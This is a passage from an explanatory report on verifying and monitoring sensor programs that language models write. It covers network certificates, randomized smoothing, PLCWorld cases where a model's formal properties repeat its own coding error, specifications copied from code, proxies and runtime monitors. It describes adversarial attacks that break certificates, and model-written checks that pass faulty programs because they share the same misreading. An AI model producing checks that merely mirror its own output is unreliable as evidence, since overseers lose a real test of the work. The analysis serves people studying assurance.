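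If the bounds are tight enough, they certify the network. If they aren't, the result is "unknown", and a complete verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again. For networks built from common ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of cases can double with each unit.

Verifiers handle networks of useful size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes benchmarks that include an image network with 138 million parameters and three networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft part from a window of sensor readings. One property for these three networks allows 2 to 16 of the inputs to change by 5% to 40%.

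The verifiers themselves make mistakes. The winning tool solved 3,164 problems and had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool had 94. Rounding also causes difficulty here, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues checked each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software version, and they acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may give different results in another setup.

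These certificates are weaker than the heart-rate proof in that each one covers only inputs close to one window, while the proof covers every window that satisfies its assumption. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, because a network that labels everything as walking would get a certificate for every window.

Certificates for networks are stronger in another respect, because they start from the raw readings. The heart-rate proof started from the peaks the program had already found, and had to assume that none was missing. A certificate for a network that reads the ECG directly doesn't need that assumption, and the network can't get one if a disturbance within the stated limit could change its answer. A readable program with an unproved peak detector may therefore offer less assurance against noise than a small network with a certificate.

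### How far certificates reach for language models

The methods that track bounds through a network have not scaled to large language models with billions of parameters, according to *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). The vision transformers in the 2026 competition, which share the basic design of language models, had only two or three layers. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found tighter bounds that certify many cases earlier methods could not. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *LipNeXt* (2026) reaches billions of parameters, but only with networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, so it can't certify an existing language model.

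Randomized smoothing works at that scale because it uses only the model's outputs. For text, the tester makes many copies of the input, hides a random selection of the tokens in each, and asks the model to label every copy. The most frequent label becomes the answer. Suppose each copy shows only 10% of the tokens and 85% of the copies produce "walking". Changing three tokens can affect at most 30% of the copies, so at least 55% still produce "walking", which remains the most frequent label.

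The tester can only estimate these percentages from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The guarantee applies to the vote, which may be less accurate than the model's ordinary answer because each copy hides so much of the input. According to *LipNeXt*, each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested such certificates on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. On one task, ordinary attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates. They attribute this to small changes in the text that send tokens through different parts. Their method, which also certifies the routing, reduced the figure to zero. The size of the failure is surprising because the argument for smoothing applies to any fixed rule from input to label, regardless of how the rule works internally. Some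 of the attacks may have changed the model's ordinary answer, which the certificates don't cover.

These certificates cover the wrong kind of change for sensor readings, because they limit how many tokens may change but not by how much. Mains hum moves nearly every reading in a window by a small amount, so it changes far more tokens than these certificates allow. Most of the methods also require the model to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas direct inference with step-by-step reasoning writes its answer token by token. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying models that answer this way as still a challenge.

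Each decision would also require its own set of runs. A day of ECG contains 17,280 five-second windows, so at a thousand runs per window, certifying the answers for one patient would take over 17 million queries.

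## What remains undetected when every check has passed

A sensor program can still fail after reviewers have approved it, it has passed its tests, and a tool has proved that it meets its specification. The specification may be wrong, the sensor may not measure what the user asked about, the readings may be false, or the program may be used on people or in conditions that the test recordings did not include.

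### When the program and its specification share a mistake

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for industrial controllers and ran the programs in a simulated factory. In one task, a gripper has to release a part onto a receiver, and an input called X22 comes on once the receiver has the part. The program treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready, and kept the gripper closed until X22 came on. But X22 could come on only after the gripper opened, so the program waited through all 1,600 control cycles without releasing the part.

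This program, which came from Agents4PLC, had passed a formal check. In that system, a language model also writes the properties that a model checker then tries to prove. Two of the properties contained the same misreading, requiring X22 to be on before the gripper opened. The checker had no model of the factory and let X22 take any value at any time, so the check couldn't reveal that X22 never comes on while the gripper is closed.

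The model had written the properties from the task description, without seeing the code. Hiding the code did not expose the error, because the model misread the description both when it wrote the code and when it wrote the properties.

The simulation revealed the mistake because it connects the program's outputs to its later inputs. In each cycle:

1. the program reads the sensor inputs and sets its outputs;
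2. the simulator moves the devices and parts accordingly, allowing each device its response time;
3. the new positions determine the sensor inputs for the next cycle.

When a test replays recorded inputs, the program's actions don't affect those inputs. If the recording came from a working controller, input X22 comes on at some point whatever the new program does, so the faulty program opens the gripper a little late and appears to work.

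Kim and colleagues ran PLCWorld's 100 tasks in 473 combinations of task and conditions. GPT-5.5, writing programs without tools or feedback, completed 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs completed 758 cases but broke a safety rule in 71 of them.

In most failures, the program did not reach a valid completion by the deadline, but few of these programs were just slow. When Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadline, only 45 of these 2,429 cases succeeded.

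Kim and colleagues also tested four systems that check and repair their own programs, all using GPT-5.5. These completed 53% to 63% of cases, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 alone in a matching run, and none of the differences was clearly larger than chance. The results for Agents4PLC, which they had to rebuild from its published description, show that its formal check revealed little.

| Result of the property check | Tasks | Cases completed | Cases with a safety violation |
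|---|---|---|---|
| All properties proved | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 |
| A property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 |
| Properties true only because they never applied | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 |
| Check ran out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 |

The three failures in the first row all came from the gripper program. Programs that failed the check completed their tasks just as often as programs that passed, about 92% of the time. The rows contain different tasks, so comparing them isn't a fair measure of what proof achieves. But the similar rates suggest that many programs were rejected because the properties were wrong.

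#### Specifications copied from the code

The problem gets worse when the model can see the code while it writes the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their written requirements, without disclosing the faults. A specification that follows the requirement should make the proof fail, but only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that made it fail for the right reason.

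In one of their examples, the requirement describes a diamond of cells that starts with one cell and grows by adding every neighbouring cell. The program correctly computes the size of the *n*th diamond as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the result equals that formula, and the tool proved it at once. This proof shows only that the program computes its own formula. If the code had contained a plus sign instead of the minus, a specification copied from it would also have passed. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, its specification described how the diamond grows, which is closer to what the user asked for, but the tool couldn't complete the proof.

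With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 of the 903 faulty programs passed. In 27 of these cases, GPT-5.5 had apparently copied the program's error into the specification, and in the other six the specification was too weak to expose the error. Only 126 of 500 correct programs passed, so if half of all programs were faulty, about one in eight of those that passed would be faulty. With specifications from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the share would be nearly four in ten. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, so these figures probably understate what the models can do.

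When the models worked out the expected behaviour from the requirement before looking at the code, the number of faithful specifications rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Repeated revision, with a language model as judge, raised it to 799.

Specifications that are too strict are less dangerous than ones that are too loose, because correct programs fail and someone investigates. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a specification for finding the first longest string in a list. It accidentally ruled out lists that contain the longest string twice, so no program could satisfy it.

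#### What independence adds

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard calculation for independent safeguards. If two components each fail at most once in *n* cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. For example, if a model misreads a signal in one task out of 20, and an engineer who writes the specification separately is wrong equally often, both are wrong in one task out of 400, provided their errors are unrelated. If the same model writes both the program and the specification, the figure could be close to one in 20.

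The engineer doesn't have to specify everything. For the gripper, one useful property is that a part held over a ready receiver is eventually released. To prove or refute this, the checker also needs the fact that X22 comes on only after release. That fact should come from the equipment's documentation, not from the model that wrote the program.

A simulator is a second description of the equipment, and it can be wrong too. PLCWorld leaves out contact forces and bending, and Kim and colleagues have not compared its device responses with measurements from real machines. They also revised 18 of their 100 task descriptions after four practitioners reviewed them. Still, whoever builds a simulator has to decide when X22 comes on, so a misreading of X22 is much harder to overlook.

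### Questions the data cannot answer

Every line can be correct in a program that a language model writes to return a location from accelerometer readings, even if those readings cannot reveal location. Patherya and colleagues point out that such a program may, for example, train a classifier on the three axes. A scope check like Flash-Fusion's is the best remedy so far, but it relies on a model's assessment of what the columns can reveal.

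A proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one the user meant, is harder to catch because it often works. Kim and colleagues give the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift, using elapsed time as a proxy for a secure grip. If the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close and the program waits 0.15 seconds, the program works when the gripper closes within that time, but otherwise the lift rises without the part. In this case, the program should read a sensor that detects the grip, if the machine has one.

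Sometimes no sensor measures the intended quantity. In the question about the university bus, the program used the variance of the acceleration as a proxy for road roughness, but a bus also shakes more when it goes faster. Driving the same stretch at two speeds would show how much the program's roughness estimate depends on speed.

The pneumonia records are a real case with higher stakes. The risk of dying after hospital treatment was used as a proxy for the risk of being sent home, but patients with asthma had a lower risk than other patients after hospital treatment and a higher risk if sent home. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the wrong rule.

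Dalrymple and colleagues add that a proxy may track the real goal well until something starts to optimise the proxy. This happened with the accuracy score of AutoIOT's heartbeat program.

### False readings

A correct program can do harm if its sensor is wrong. In February 2026, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, gave its most serious classification to a recall of some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar (American Hospital Association, *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors*, 2026). The affected sensors gave readings below the true level, which could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin (FDA, 2026). By 7 January 2026, the manufacturer had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

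Suppose a program warns its user when glucose falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The true level is 110, the sensor reports 65, and the program gives a warning, as its specification requires. Nobody could find the sensor's error by reading the code. A proof that the warning is reliable when readings are off by up to 5 would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to an error of 45.

Slow drift also gets past checks designed for sudden faults. If the program rejects any reading that differs from the previous one by more than 20 units, it will accept every reading from a sensor that drifts down by one unit an hour. After two days, that sensor reads 48 units too low.

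The best remedy is a second measurement that doesn't share the fault. In an earlier recall, some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave readings that were too high. The FDA told users that the blood glucose meter built into the handheld reader was unaffected and that they could use it to check at any time. But each check needs a drop of blood, so few people will do one every hour, and a sensor can be wrong for a long time in between.

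Readings can also go missing, or come from a device in the wrong place. In later tests by Shen and colleagues, missing data stopped most programs from AutoIOT and similar systems. That failure was relatively safe because it was visible. A misplaced device usually causes no visible failure. Misplacement may partly explain why the unmodified network in the SenseAgent tests did badly when both the person and the sensor position were new. The swapped signals in recording 114 are a simpler case, and comparing heartbeat shapes in the two channels would reveal the swap.

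Deliberate interference is harder to detect than an accidental fault, because faults often produce strange readings, while an attacker can aim for ordinary-looking ones. Someone who can influence a sensor's surroundings can influence the decision. A digital signature shows that nobody altered a reading after the sensor sent it, but not that the sensor measured the right thing. Formal proof doesn't remove this risk either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Using sensors of different types in different places makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive them all consistently.

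### New people and new settings

A program can also fail on perfect sensor readings if they come from people unlike those in the recordings used to develop and test it. This happened with the stair-climbing classifier in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

Even if a program detects a condition equally well everywhere, its warnings can become much less reliable. Suppose a bradycardia program flags 95% of patients who have a dangerously slow heart and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a ward where one patient in five has the condition, 83% of its flags are right:

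0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

Among the general public, where perhaps one person in a hundred has the condition, the same calculation gives 16%, so most warnings are false even though the program, the sensor and both error rates are unchanged. Before moving a program to a new setting, someone should therefore test it on recordings from that setting and recalculate the share of warnings that are correct.

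People may also change their behavior because the system is there. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the test no longer reflects the conditions on the road. Similarly, a patient who trusts a monitor may stop checking for symptoms.

### How far a guarantee reaches into the world

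Every proof about a sensor program relies on assumptions about the sensor and its surroundings. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish a guarantee about a mathematical model from one about the real device. The first implies the second only if every assumption connecting the model to the device is true. They collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers on control, verification and monitoring. The papers often stated assumptions about sensing imprecisely, and rarely stated those about neural networks at all.

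Researchers disagree about how much this limits formal methods. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems in critical roles should have a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

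They give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and it can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting a single action. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

They also give a simple formula for the uncertainty. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

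(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee weakens quickly for a program that runs all the time. The alarm rule from the previous section receives one heart rate a second, or 86,400 a day. If the assumptions about the sensor have a one-in-a-million chance of failing each second, the probability that they hold throughout is about 92% for a day and 7% for a month. The probability of avoiding a wrong alarm is at least this high, since a failed assumption doesn't always cause one. But a proof that covers any number of steps still gives much less assurance about a real patient than about the program.

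In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, objects that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. The talk criticizes a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the material in human cells does, so nobody could write the world model that such a proof requires.

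The speaker does not oppose formal verification, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model. They disagree mainly about how good such models can become. For sensor programs, that depends on the application. An engineer can measure and record the range of times a gripper takes to close, but no one can list every way that a loose electrode, a moving patient and an unusual heart might combine.

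#### Specifying the whole system

A further difficulty for programs that interpret the world is that some concepts, such as "walking", are impossible to define by formula. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates this with a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Seshia and colleagues, lists formal specification and modelling the environment among five challenges for the field. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

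Engineers can't define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so Seshia suggests specifying the whole system instead of the part that interprets the sensor, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues adopt. Engineers can require that the car never hits a pedestrian, then search in simulation for scenes where it does. VERIFAI generates the scenes from a description of features like the positions of other cars, so the tester knows what is really in each one.

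Some system-level rules hold even when the readings are false. An insulin pump that can never deliver more than a fixed dose per hour limits the harm from a sensor that reads too high, and a tool can prove this limit without any assumption about the sensor. The rule doesn't help when the sensor reads too low and the pump withholds insulin. Requiring a minimum dose would protect against that fault, but would endanger a patient whose glucose really is low. The pump needs a true reading to distinguish the two cases.

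### Checking the assumptions during operation

Because nobody can prove these assumptions in advance, the main remedy is to check them while the program runs. Dalrymple and colleagues include monitors that do this in their design for self-driving cars. If the monitors detect that an assumption of the world model no longer holds, the car switches to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

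For a heart monitor, the checks might look like this:

| Assumption | Check during operation | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every electrode touches the skin | Look for a flat signal | Two electrodes in each other's places |
| The sampling rate is right | Count the readings that arrive in a minute | A device that repeats old readings to fill a gap |
| The detected peaks are heartbeats | Compare the heart rate with a pulse sensor on the finger | Movement that disturbs both sensors |
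| The patient resembles those in the test recordings | Compare peak heights and intervals with the recordings | An athlete whose slow heart rate is healthy |

The first two checks require few resources and work well for the faults they target. The last is the weakest, because it can detect unusual readings but not ordinary readings with an unusual meaning. Learned components make the latter even harder to detect. One approach compares the numbers that a network computes internally for the current input with those for known examples. But *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), which develops such a method, acknowledges that inputs with similar internal numbers may still differ in the way that matters.

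A monitor also has to leave time to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that for every monitored assumption, engineers specify the signal, the threshold, the response, its deadline and the person responsible. It also advises watching for gradual change, such as tasks that take longer and longer. A time limit on each task would have caught the stuck gripper, though it would not have explained the fault.

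A check that wrongly flags one five-second window in a thousand produces about 17 false alerts per patient per day, or nearly 350 on a ward of 20. Staff will start to ignore them. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but leaves more real faults undetected.

Detecting a fault doesn't settle what to do next. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that detection alone can't prevent harm, and that stopping safely doesn't get the task done. A heart monitor that stops giving answers when its signal looks wrong avoids giving a false one but leaves the patient unwatched, so it has to alert someone.

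*Physical AI* also warns that one shared failure can disable several safeguards. A model that misread X22 might well write a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the gripper opens before X22 comes on. That monitor would flag every correct program and pass the faulty one.

### Which gaps direct inference shares

Direct inference shares all of these gaps. It has no formal specification to get wrong, but the model can misread the description of X22 in its prompt and make the same wrong decision. The model can also name a location that the data don't contain, and it receives the same false readings from a faulty sensor. On new people, direct inference did better than trained classifiers in some tests and worse in others.

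Readable code helps most with misread signals and missing information. The gripper program requires X22 to be on before release. Anyone who compares that condition with the list of signals can find the mistake without running the program. Kim and colleagues used the code, the properties and the simulation records together to explain the failure. A reader can also see that a program computes location from three columns of acceleration, or roughness from their variance. When the model answers directly, its explanation may mention the same columns, but it doesn't show that the answer came from them.

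Code is less useful for finding false readings, because it stays the same when a sensor drifts. A reader can still check whether the program tests for a flat signal or compares two sensors. But this requires noticing when a check is missing, and both people and language models were bad at noticing omissions when they reviewed other programs. A written list of assumptions, like the one in the table, would give them something to look for.

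When conditions change, a cardiologist can read the fixed choices in the code, such as the cut-off of 60, and judge whether they suit a ward full of athletes. If the choice is in a network's weights, the cardiologist has to test it on recordings from the new ward, just as with direct inference.
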